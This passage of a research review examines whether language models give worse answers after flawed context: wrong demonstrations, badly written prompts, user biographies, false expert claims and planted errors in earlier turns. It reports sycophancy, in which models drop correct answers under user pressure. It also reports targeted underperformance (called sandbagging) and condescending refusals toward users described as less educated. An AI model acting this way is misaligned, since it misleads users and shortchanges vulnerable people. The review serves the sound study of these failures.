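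With four or five demonstrations, neither change affected accuracy much. With 40, each cut accuracy by about half on both the mathematics problems and the questions about dates. A test with only a few wrong examples can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

A third task asked whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips. When the examples gave reversed answers, the model reversed its own, but wrong steps with correct answers did little harm. A model can learn to swap the answers when the only choices are "yes" and "no". It can't learn such a rule from the random numbers in the mathematics problems. The model may instead have learned from them that an answer need not follow from the working, which is closer to matching the quality of the examples than to learning a new task.

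Worked mathematics examples may affect stronger models less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that shuffling the words of the examples, or replacing them with "XXX", usually had little effect on assistant versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion parameters. But a row of Xs contains no mistake to copy, so this doesn't show that these models would also ignore a plausible wrong argument.

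A drop in accuracy after adding examples isn't enough to show that a model copied errors, because correct examples can do harm too:

- In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 got 53.9 per cent of questions about a type of contract clause right with a standard few-shot prompt, and 92.9 per cent without the examples. With them, it answered "yes" 98.7 per cent of the time. The study attributes this to the prompt format and does not report any errors in the examples.
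- *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reworded the inputs of demonstrations while keeping them correct for the task. Accuracy often fell, in some cases below the level with no examples.
- In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random demonstrations with longer ones chosen from the training problems cut accuracy from 68.1 to 26.5 per cent. Using fewer of them, so that the prompt was as short as before, restored it to about 68.1.

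*From Harm to Help* (2025) studies why demonstrations can backfire on models that write long reasoning before they answer. It distinguishes between writing the reasoning and drawing an answer from it. Wrong examples could corrupt the first stage by demonstrating a bad method, or the second by showing answers that don't follow from the reasoning. A model might also detect the errors while it reasons and disregard them.

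There is still little direct evidence about how current reasoning models respond to worked examples with wrong reasoning. A good test would need a neutral baseline, a control for length, and many demonstrations, since the harm in the older models appeared only as the number of demonstrations grew.

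## Do people who write badly get worse answers?

Most people who use a chatbot type a request without code or worked examples, and many of these requests have misspellings, awkward grammar or ideas in a confusing order. If models match the quality of their context, people who write such requests should get worse answers than people who write well, even when both want the same thing.

An answer could get worse in three ways. The model could copy the prompt's errors, so that a misspelled request for a cover letter produces a misspelled cover letter. It could spell everything correctly but copy the prompt's poor organisation or narrow vocabulary. Or it could be less accurate, and suggest the wrong diagnosis to a patient who described the symptoms clumsily. The first two are forms of quality matching. Lower accuracy is harder to interpret, because it may instead occur when the model misunderstands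 the request or treats people differently depending on who they seem to be.

### What carries over into the answer

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens looked for the first two effects. They had a model translate real users' Chinese chatbot requests into English, several times each, at different levels of skill. One of the weakest versions begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". In the best version of the same request, the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". The resulting 190,911 prompts are all requests for help with writing, such as an email, a summary or a story.

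The translating model received a target level from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions from a rubric for grading learners' essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (grammar and sentence construction) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). The researchers then gave the same random sample of 5,000 prompts to 34 downloadable, open-weight models with between 0.8 and 70 billion parameters.

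Responses to weaker prompts did not consistently contain more spelling or grammar mistakes, according to an automatic checker. A base model would probably continue a badly spelled document with more misspellings. But an assistant's post-training rarely rewards misspelled answers, and the chat format marks the prompt as someone else's writing, so the user's spelling is weak evidence of how the assistant should spell.

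Weaknesses in content, organisation and vocabulary did seem to carry over. When a judge model scored the responses on the same five-part rubric, prompts that were better in these respects got higher-scoring responses. This evidence is narrower than the evidence on spelling, because it comes from three other models (Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) rather than the 34.

It is also unclear which qualities of a prompt matter. The table shows whether responses got better or worse as the prompt improved on one dimension, controlling for the other dimensions in the same analysis.

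| Quality of the prompt | How well written the response is (3 models) | Overall quality of the response (34 models) | Overall quality, pairs of similar requests (3 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Better | Better | Better |
| Organisation | Better | Left out | No clear change |
| Vocabulary | Better | Better | Better |
| Language use | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Mechanics | Worse | Better | Better |

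The first column's result for grammar and spelling is more likely to come from the five scores rising and falling together than from good grammar and spelling in a prompt making the response less well written. The researchers left organisation out of the analysis of the 34 models because its variance inflation factor was above 5. This factor equals 1 ÷ (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a variable's variation that the other variables explain, so the others explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in organisation.

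The analyses of the three models still include organisation. When scores overlap this much, a regression can overestimate the effect of one and give another a negative coefficient to compensate. The positive result for organisation is therefore about as doubtful as the negative results for grammar and mechanics. It's safer to conclude that better-written prompts get better-written responses than to say which part of good writing is responsible.

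The analysis of mirroring also doesn't control for what the user asked for. A request to compare two novels in detail will usually have richer content than a request for a birthday message, and so will a good answer to it.

Users also want some mirroring. People adjust their speech to whoever they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation, and someone who writes in short, simple sentences may prefer an answer in the same style. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the education level of its Claude models' responses tends to match that of the user's input. According to The Decoder, the correlation between the years of schooling needed to understand the prompts and the responses was above 0.92, including when the analysis compared whole countries. But this measures how hard a text is to read, and an easy answer can be excellent. Matching is more clearly a problem when the text is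 for somebody else. For example, a job applicant with weak English wants a letter that will impress the employer, even if the request for it is poorly written.

### How much worse the answers are

A second judge model rated the overall quality of the 34 models' responses from 1 to 5. Responses scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher when the prompt was one level higher on a single dimension, and the differences were largest for content and mechanics. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points.

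A weak writer is usually weak on several dimensions at once. If the estimates for the four dimensions in that analysis can simply be added together, someone one level lower on all of them loses between 0.26 and 0.46 points. That is more than the 0.21-point difference between models with 1 and 10 billion parameters, but this comparison may make the loss sound worse than it is. A difference of 0.21 points is surprisingly small for a tenfold change in size, so either size matters little for everyday writing or the judge gives good and bad responses fairly similar scores.

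The judge's ratings of 100 responses correlated only moderately (0.55) with the average of two human raters, who agreed with each other fairly well. The model that scored the prompts also scored 656 texts by learners, and those scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the learners' known proficiency. Random errors don't create a false effect, and errors in the prompt scores would usually make a real effect look smaller. A consistent bias in the judge is more worrying. If it rated clarifying questions low, for example, it would mark down a sensible reply to an unclear prompt.

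A bigger concern is that the weaker prompts may have contained less information. For the lowest content level, the translating model was told to make ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", which could lead it to leave things out. The judge compared each response with a clean translation of the original request, not with the prompt the answering model received. If a weak translation dropped the user's 120-word limit, for example, the answering model would lose marks for not following an instruction that was missing from its prompt.

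To check for this, the researchers had human raters score 100 of the translations on how well they preserved the original meaning. The scores averaged 4.13 out of 5 and had almost no correlation with the target levels (between −0.11 and 0.07). A sample of 100 can't rule out a modest loss of information in the weaker versions, and even a small loss could matter for some tasks. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), for instance, found that answers to medical questions became significantly more reliable when the question included enough clinical data.

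The result for mechanics is less open to this objection, because a reader can usually still work out a misspelled word. Better mechanics went with better responses in the main analysis and in the pairs of similar requests. The models did not reproduce the spelling mistakes, so copying them can't explain the worse responses. The responses may have been worse because the exchange looked careless, or because the misspellings made the request harder to process.

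Usage data offer some evidence that people who write badly get worse answers, but can't settle the question. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months wrote prompts at a 6 per cent higher education level than others and had a 10 per cent higher success rate. The type of task and the user's country did not explain the difference in success. But early users may differ from others in other ways, and they may have learned to ask for what they need rather than to write more fluently.

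### Misspelled instructions for a clean task

Translation allows a cleaner test, because researchers can put mistakes in the instruction without changing the text to be translated. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, did this with six models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of their instructions begins "Tranzlate dhiss from", followed by the correctly spelled names of the languages and an error-free sentence to translate. A model that matches the quality of its context should produce a sloppier translation of that sentence.

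Scores fell as the spelling got worse, but the translations mostly stayed the same. The models lost marks for adding things the instruction told them to leave out, such as an introductory phrase, a copy of the original sentence or a paraphrase of the prompt. The OpenAI model was an exception, since its lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Models often produced a valid translation even when random changes had made the instruction unreadable to people.

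Awkward phrasing did little harm, and with one of the four basic prompts it was associated with better scores. The choice of prompt affected quality more than most realistic mistakes did, so on these tasks a user with poor spelling could get better results than one with perfect spelling by using a better prompt.

Schmidtová and colleagues found that translation quality correlated more strongly with how closely the prompt resembled the original when letters were changed at random (0.77) than when the changes imitated human spelling mistakes (0.49). If models treated misspellings as a sign of a weak writer, the realistic mistakes should do more harm, because no human writer would make the random changes. The result instead points towards a robustness failure, where noise disrupts the model's ability to do the task. The evidence isn't strong, because a correlation measures how consistently quality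 fell rather than how far, and because the random changes went up to altering every character, a wider range that tends to raise a correlation.

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, tested three small, older OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice law questions with a typo in every second, third or fourth word. Accuracy generally fell, but more typos did not always lower it further. One model began several answers with "Likely a typo...", although the prompt asked only for a choice. The experiment used few questions and very dense typos, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a user mistypes a word or two.

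Typos also did limited harm to medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered about 200 messages from patients and asked four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, whether each patient should manage at home, see a doctor or have a test. Adding typos made the models change their advice about managing at home 7.0 percentage points more often than with unaltered messages. More dramatic language raised the rate by 12.9 points.

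But changed advice isn't always worse. The researchers also counted mistakes in which a model recommended too little care. Typos raised these mistakes by 1.8 points for managing at home and by a statistically insignificant 1.1 points for seeing a doctor, and had no real effect for tests. Treating the first set of figures as a measure of harm would overstate the damage from typos several times over.

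### The same illness in a patient's words

Losses are larger when the whole account is rewritten. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 cases from medical exam questions in three ways: as a clinician would write them, in the voice of a patient under financial strain, and in the voice of a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. A separate check confirmed that every original fact was still there.

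Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered 63.5 per cent of the questions correctly when given the clinical version, and 54.6 and 53.1 per cent when given the two patients' versions. Every model did worse with both patients' versions, and the drop was no smaller for the larger models.

In one case, a patient with a form of dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." The clinical version has "no hallucinations". When given the clinical version, 8 of 11 models chose the right disease, but when given the patient's words, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, in which hallucinations are typical. The models seem to have misread the mention of spirits as a symptom, which has little to do with the quality of the writing.

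The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, often gave the patient's age indirectly, and usually added details such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues found that length and added details didn't explain the drop, and that the missing ages explained a small part of it. The most useful check came from 84 cases in which the model that wrote the retellings had accidentally pasted the complete original text after the patient's story. Accuracy in these cases was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical version, so missing facts can't be the reason.

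The researchers then tried to recover the lost accuracy, using the 11 models that could carry out all the steps. Telling a model to ignore how the patient talks closed only 14 per cent of the gap, mainly by making answers to the clinical version worse. When the same model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical case and then answered from that, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points. Rewriting led to correct answers on 57 per cent of the questions that a model had previously got right only from the clinical version, but it spoiled 20 per cent of the answers that had been right without it.

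So in many cases the model had the facts and the knowledge it needed and still gave the wrong answer. The experiment doesn't show why the patient's voice led to worse answers, because rewriting would help under either of two possible explanations. The model may have learned from ordinary conversation that laypeople's medical talk comes with laypeople's diagnoses, which would be a kind of quality matching. Or it may just have been worse at picking out the relevant facts.

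Doctors are a useful comparison because they also have to see past the way a patient talks. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), physicians and five older models judged the same cases before and after changes to the patient's tone or gender. The analysis kept only the cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. On these, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 1.3 points, but it was the least accurate before the changes.

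These rewrites tended to make models recommend more unnecessary care, whereas the 2025 study by some of the same researchers found that altered messages led models to recommend too little. The two studies used different models and cases, so the contrast is limited evidence, but it looks more like instability than a steady drop to a lower standard. An anxious or dramatic message also isn't badly written, so the tone experiments are weaker evidence about quality matching than the typo experiments.

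### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

A badly written prompt could lead to a worse answer in two ways. The model may imitate the poor writing, or it may treat the writing as a clue about the user and answer them differently. To test the second explanation, a user can say in perfect English that they left school at twelve. That prompt has no flaws to imitate, so a worse answer must come from how the model treats people it takes to be less educated. A flawed text tests imitation, and it does so best when somebody else wrote it, such as a colleague, because then its flaws are no evidence about the user.

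In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models biographies that described the user as "very educated" or "very uneducated", then asked questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. They reported that models endorsed more misconceptions for the uneducated user. They called this sandbagging, although it doesn't involve hiding abilities from an evaluator. They worried that training on human approval teaches a model to give weaker answers to people who can't tell the difference. This differs from agreeing with a user's stated mistake, because the user has offered no opinion.

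That experiment had no neutral baseline. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added one by also asking the questions without a user biography. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now several generations old. On TruthfulQA, all three were significantly less accurate when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker of English than when there was no biography. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both.

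The effect was weaker on ordinary science questions. Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users. Llama 3 was only marginally less accurate, and only for less educated users who were also non-native speakers. GPT-4 showed no significant difference. One would expect a weaker effect here if a model gives less educated people the popular answer, because most science questions don't have a popular wrong answer.

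Part of Claude's loss came from refusing to answer. It refused about 11 per cent of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. One refusal told the user that the subject seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with fewer than 1 per cent for highly educated users. Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it had the knowledge to answer them.

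Real users seldom introduce themselves like this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that a model wrote most of the biographies and that they verge on caricature, which may have exaggerated the results. Biographies that imitate broken English also bring back the flawed text that the method should keep out. The findings may matter more for assistants that store facts about a user and reuse them in later conversations.

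A repeat of the 2022 experiment found no significant differences in accuracy. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, put similar biographies before 750 reasoning questions and tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was about 1 per cent lower with either biography than with none, and 0.1 per cent higher for the uneducated user than for the educated one. With 4,500 answers per biography, the experiment would probably have detected a large effect.

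The two studies from 2024 tested some of the same models, so their results most likely differ because they used different questions. Vaugrante and colleagues used arithmetic, logic, science and common-sense problems and left out TruthfulQA. A user's education may change which beliefs a model goes along with but have little influence on whether it can solve a problem. If so, the effect is closer to sycophancy than to a general drop in quality.

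None of the biography experiments included a model from 2025 or later. Newer evidence comes from speech, where an accent can reveal a non-native speaker even if the words are flawless. *RedVox* (2026) compared how eight speech models responded to native and non-native speakers of English. Six treated the non-native speakers worse to a statistically significant degree, but for most models the difference was negligible. The study graded responses for safety and fairness, so accuracy could follow a different pattern.

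## Do models repeat mistakes made earlier in a conversation?

In a conversation, a mistake can come from the user or the model. Users who get a fact wrong usually need a correction but may not welcome one, so training on people's preferences can teach a model not to correct them. This incentive doesn't apply to the model's own mistakes, but they stay in the context as part of the input for every later reply.

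As with flawed code, the model may copy a specific wrong answer from earlier in the conversation, or its work may get worse in general and include new mistakes.

### Mistakes the user makes

In an early test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants to comment on famous poems but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, even though they could identify the right poet when asked directly. In this test and three others, all five assistants were sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with or deferred to the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues also found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, which may partly explain the sycophancy.

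In the poem test, the wrong name is part of the user's request, like a bug in a file, and the user doesn't argue for it or ask the model to agree with it. This makes this form of sycophancy very similar to quality matching. But we can't tell from a repeated name whether the rest of the commentary got worse.

Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, measured how often models adopt a wrong answer from someone who claims to be an expert. They asked 22 models the same 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice. The second time, they added a line endorsing a wrong option, such as "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct".

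Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model, chose the expert's wrong answer 94 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-4, from 2023, followed the expert on 80 per cent of questions, and its accuracy fell from 72 to 18 per cent. GPT-4.1 followed the expert on 10 per cent, and its accuracy barely changed.

Even these rates overstate the expert's influence on the best models, because they include mistakes that a model also made without the expert. GPT-5 chose the expert's answer 47 times, but in 35 of those cases it had already chosen the same answer on its own. The expert changed GPT-5's answer in only 12 cases, less than 1 per cent of the questions.

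When models changed their answers, they almost always copied the expert's. GPT-4 changed 698 correct answers to the expert's wrong answer and only 3 to a different wrong answer. Across all 22 models, about 95 per cent of the changes from a correct answer were to the expert's answer. If the expert's claim had only made the models more error-prone in general, their new errors would have been spread over the three wrong options, and about a third would have matched the claim.

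Audio models show a similar pattern. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) tested five older models that answer questions about recordings. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models sometimes abandoned a correct one. In 14 of 18 combinations of model and question set, more than 60 per cent of these changed answers matched the suggestion.

Some deference to experts is sensible, since a doctor's opinion is good evidence when a model is unsure about a medical question. GPT-5 adopted the expert's claim on 9 per cent of questions about global facts but never on elementary mathematics, where a model can work out the answer itself. A fairer test would also include experts who are right, because a model that ignored every expert would do very well on this one.

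A wrong answer can mislead a model more when it comes with a convincing argument. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, gave eight models 20 probability problems with counterintuitive answers. When the user suggested a wrong number, accuracy fell by an average of 11 per cent of its original value. It fell by 7 per cent when the researchers used a fallacious argument they had written, and by 34 per cent when they used an argument another model had given for a wrong answer.

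With so few problems, the difference between 7 and 11 per cent means little, but 34 per cent is much higher. Avena and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the models gave, so the models may have copied the suggested number or made new mistakes while following the argument. The result also matters for a model's own mistakes, because those usually come with an argument written by a model.

### Pressure over several turns

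Real users often repeat themselves or push back. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026), another model plays the user and adapts to the assistant's replies over five exchanges. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review presses the assistant to justify manipulating the results of a product test. A judge model then scores the whole conversation.

In 390 conversations that tested for sycophancy, the failure rates of eight models from 2026 ranged from 26 per cent (Grok 4.6) to 64 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The most common failure, which occurred in 33 per cent of the conversations on average, was abandoning a well-supported position when the user insisted without offering new evidence. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so a test with only one reply would have missed nearly all of them.

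These rates are much higher than GPT-5's 4 per cent with the false expert, but they measure something broader. Pulipaka and colleagues also count flattery and advice skewed towards the user's view, so many failures don't involve a repeated error. They also made the scenarios deliberately hard. They wrote two versions of each and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one, kept that one. The rates therefore don't measure how often models give in during ordinary conversations.

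An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models. The failure rate fell from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The models could therefore hold their positions in most of the conversations where they had given in without the instruction.

The same instruction made the models worse at acknowledging users' feelings. In another 110 conversations, the judge checked whether the assistant acknowledged what the user had shared, such as fear or self-doubt, and represented it accurately. With the instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.9 to 25.5 per cent. The rate rose for all eight models, but the increase was statistically significant for only five.

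A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth largely avoided this drawback. It reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9 per cent, and the four models given it each failed the warmth test in at most 2 of the 110 conversations. But the researchers had adjusted the prompt by hand to do well under their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Models seem to learn to give in to objections during post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version sometimes did. If the user also named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

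This behaviour is hard to explain as an inference about the quality of the text, because base models should make that inference at least as strongly. It probably has a different cause from the original Codex result, which came from a model with no post-training. It also doesn't seem like a sensible response to evidence, because an objection should affect an answer the model is unsure of more than one it is confident in.

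### When the mistake appears to be the model's own

Nam and colleagues compared the user's mistakes with the model's own on the same tasks. In one condition, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the conversation already contains the question and a wrong reply from the assistant, often several times, and the user asks again. The researchers planted these replies, which appear to the model as its own earlier answers whether or not it would have given them. The user never says whether these replies were right.

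The study covers ten models, but its main results for coding and mathematics are averages over three: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In coding, accuracy fell by 36 per cent after five turns containing the assistant's own mistakes, and by 45 per cent when the user suggested the mistake. In mathematics, it fell by 37 and 39 per cent respectively. These are percentages of the original score, not percentage points. The results differ greatly between the three models.

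| Accuracy on 43 problems about shapes | No planted error | Error in two earlier replies | Error suggested by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

GPT-4.1 lost 64 per cent of its score after errors in earlier replies presented as its own, while Sonnet 4.6 lost only 6 per cent. Sonnet was much more affected when the mistake was the user's, but for the other two models it made little difference who had made it.

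The coding result is harder to interpret because each model worked on 50 problems that it had failed at its first attempt. Scores on such problems are likely to be low even without a planted error, so a small drop in points can be a large relative drop. A fall from 20 to 12 per cent, for example, is only 8 points but a 40 per cent decrease. The experiment closely matches the situation of a user who finds a bug easier to fix in a new session, but it doesn't measure how much a mistake would hurt on problems that the model normally solves.

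Being able to solve a problem reliably protects some models from planted errors more than others. Nam and colleagues conclude that initial ability offers little protection, because accuracy before and after the planted errors was only weakly correlated. That is true of GPT-4.1 and several small models. But the correlation was 0.70 or higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro under both kinds of error, and 0.52 and 0.74 for Sonnet 4.6 under the two kinds. These two models mostly kept solving the problems they had solved reliably before.

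The researchers also asked the three models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to track their employees. With no added context, fewer than 5 per cent of answers went against the model's usual view. The share rose to 28 per cent when the opposite view appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and to 18 per cent when the user expressed it.

This might suggest that models defer more to themselves than to the user, but repetition could also explain the difference, since the opposite view appeared twice in the model's supposed replies and only once in the user's message. Staying consistent within a conversation is also reasonable when a question has no agreed answer.

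In the tests of small open models, repeated errors lowered accuracy more than a single error did. Averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 65 per cent with no errors to 59 after one and 49 after five. Gemma 2 2B's fell from 41 to 24 to 16 per cent. If anything, the user's request for another answer should have been a hint that the previous one was wrong.

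### Copying one answer or working less carefully

Nam and colleagues gave seven small open models 198 difficult science questions with four options each. They counted how many of the models' wrong answers matched the planted one to see whether the models were copying. If a model's errors were unrelated to the planted answer, about a third of them would match it by chance.

| Source of the planted error | Lowest share of wrong answers that matched it | Median model | Highest share |
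|---|---|---|---|
| User, once | 35% | 61% | 89% |
| Assistant, twice | 45% | 66% | 87% |
| Assistant, five times | 65% | 83% | 94% |
| Assistant, ten times | 75% | 90% | 99% |

The paper puts this at more than 75 per cent, but that holds for all seven models only after ten repetitions. After a single suggestion from the user, Gemma 2 2B matched it about as often as chance would predict, while Qwen2.5 3B matched it in nearly nine of ten wrong answers.

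Counting a model's other errors shows whether it also got worse in general. With no planted errors, Qwen3 4B answered 81 of the 198 questions correctly and 117 wrongly. If those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 78 would differ from the planted answer. After five planted errors, the model got only 30 questions right, but 152 of its 168 wrong answers were the planted one. The other 16 are far fewer than 78, so copying accounts for the whole loss in accuracy.

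The models copied correct answers too. The small models' answers became about as uniform after the researchers planted the right option as after they planted a wrong one.

A test with working code had a similar result. In one task, the model had to write code that checks whether a single swap can turn a three-letter string into "abc", and the planted solution lists the answer for every possible string. Sonnet 4.6 never wrote such a list on its own, but it did so in all 50 attempts after seeing one. Across five tasks and the three larger models, 55 per cent of solutions used the planted approach when the example came from the user, 41 per cent when it appeared as the model's own, and 5 per cent when there was no example. The paper's text gives the first two figures as 28 and 20 per cent, but those are average counts out of 50 attempts.

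If these models were estimating how careful the writer was, right and wrong examples should have had different effects on them. They seem to have repeated whatever answer was already in the conversation. This is harmful when that answer is wrong, but it is weak evidence of a general drop in quality.

### Mistakes that can't be copied

Testing for such a drop requires a task where the right answer changes every time, so that the model can't fail just by repeating an old one. The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues comes close. The model receives a list that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user gives one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total.

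Models often fail long tasks even if they never get worse. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, and the turns are independent, then

chance of t turns without a mistake = p<sup>t</sup>.

A model that is 99 per cent accurate on each turn has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of completing 100 turns without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake does not automatically lower the later scores.

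The model's accuracy at turn 100 fell as more errors were planted in its earlier answers, even though the conversation stayed the same length. This effect is called self-conditioning, meaning that the model becomes more likely to make a mistake after seeing its own earlier ones.

Larger models handled long conversations better than smaller ones. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all now superseded, each have more than 200 billion parameters. They were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns were correct, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added more errors to the history. This drop may be because larger models are better at predicting how a text is likely to continue.

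This is better evidence of lower general quality than the multiple-choice results, because a new wrong total is rarely a copy of an old one. But there are other explanations. For example, if the total should have gone from 57 to 67 but the planted answer is 80, the model could either continue from 80 or correct the sum, and a correction would be scored as a mistake. That probably explains little of the drop, since a model that answers immediately can hardly add up 100 numbers again.

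Another possibility is that the model learned only that the totals in this conversation don't follow from the words, rather than learning to be careless in general. Random answers in worked mathematics examples may have had a similar effect on older models. One could test this by planting mistakes in a different task, such as spelling, earlier in the conversation and checking whether the sums still got worse.

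### Does thinking protect a model from its own mistakes?

Qwen3 models can "think", meaning they write out their reasoning before they answer. With thinking turned on, they no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which taught these models to think, rewards success at a task and may weaken their tendency to continue the context in the most likely way. Thinking may also make each turn more independent of the previous ones, especially because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to the earlier answers.

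A model that ignores its earlier totals has to add up the words again. It can do that here because all the words are still in the context, so the planted errors need not affect the result. In many real tasks, a model can't start over like this. A coding agent that broke a file 20 steps ago, for example, has to work with the broken file.

Simpler methods worked less well:

- Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. This comparison is less clean, because the researchers also had to add artificial reasoning to the history.
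- Asking the models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first. But the extra text soon filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process, and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.
- Deleting all but the most recent turns improved results for Gemma 3 12B. This removes old errors but also shortens the context, so either change could be responsible. It is also only possible when the model doesn't need the deleted turns.

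Other experiments found more mixed effects of thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could think for up to 2,048 tokens in the mathematics test by Nam and colleagues, but it still lost 41 per cent of its score after two planted replies. Avena and colleagues found that reasoning gave no clear protection against a user's wrong suggestion. But in the experiment by Celebi and colleagues, Grok 4 Fast adopted the expert's wrong answer on 8 per cent of questions with reasoning and 33 per cent without. Reasoning also raised its accuracy on the plain questions from 74 to 91 per cent, which may have made it harder to mislead.

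Thinking may help mainly when it lets a model reach the answer without relying on the flawed text. A model can easily redo addition, but not a difficult problem about shapes. The planted error was usually the model's own most common mistake on that problem, so a fresh attempt could easily repeat it.

The direct evidence that thinking removes self-conditioning comes from one family of thinking models on one artificial task, and newer models may behave differently. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a later study of the same family, still cites the finding.

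### Conversations that go wrong on their own

Planted mistakes make an experiment easier to interpret, but they may not resemble the mistakes in real conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) let models make their own mistakes. They simulated conversations in which the user either gave all the information at once or revealed it over several turns. Across six kinds of task, models performed 39 per cent worse on average when the information was spread over several turns.

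Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered before they had all the facts, then failed to recover from their early mistakes even after the user's last message supplied what was missing. They conclude that models "get lost" after a wrong turn.

We can't attribute the whole 39 per cent to quality matching, because the conversations containing the model's premature answers were also longer and arranged the information differently. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can still do the task, and that they fail mainly because they misunderstand what the user wants.

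*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) gives more evidence that models are able to do better. The study trained small open models to imitate the same models' performance on complete requests, and they then reached 92 to 100 per cent of that performance when the information came in pieces. It also reports that the leading models of the time still did worse in such conversations.

Agents can get stuck in a similar way. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks, using other researchers' notes on what went wrong. They estimate that about 20 per cent of the failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The figure was 33 per cent in WebShop, where agents shop online, and 48 per cent in ALFWorld, where they do household tasks in a simulated home. In one WebShop failure, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through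 irrelevant results.

These estimates are rough because whether a step was a mistake is often a matter of judgement. An agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one, not because the earlier failures are in its context. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by restarting the agent from the same point in the task, with a summary of the facts in place of its failed attempts, and seeing whether it does better.

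## Is this a failure of capability or of alignment?

If models do worse after flawed text because they lack some ability, more capable models should fix the problem. If they have the ability but don't use it for the user, the problem may persist or get worse as models become more capable. Chen and colleagues tested Codex with buggy examples to look for the second kind of problem, which they expected to become the most serious kind in the long run, even if it did little harm in 2021.

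### Trying to do what the user wants

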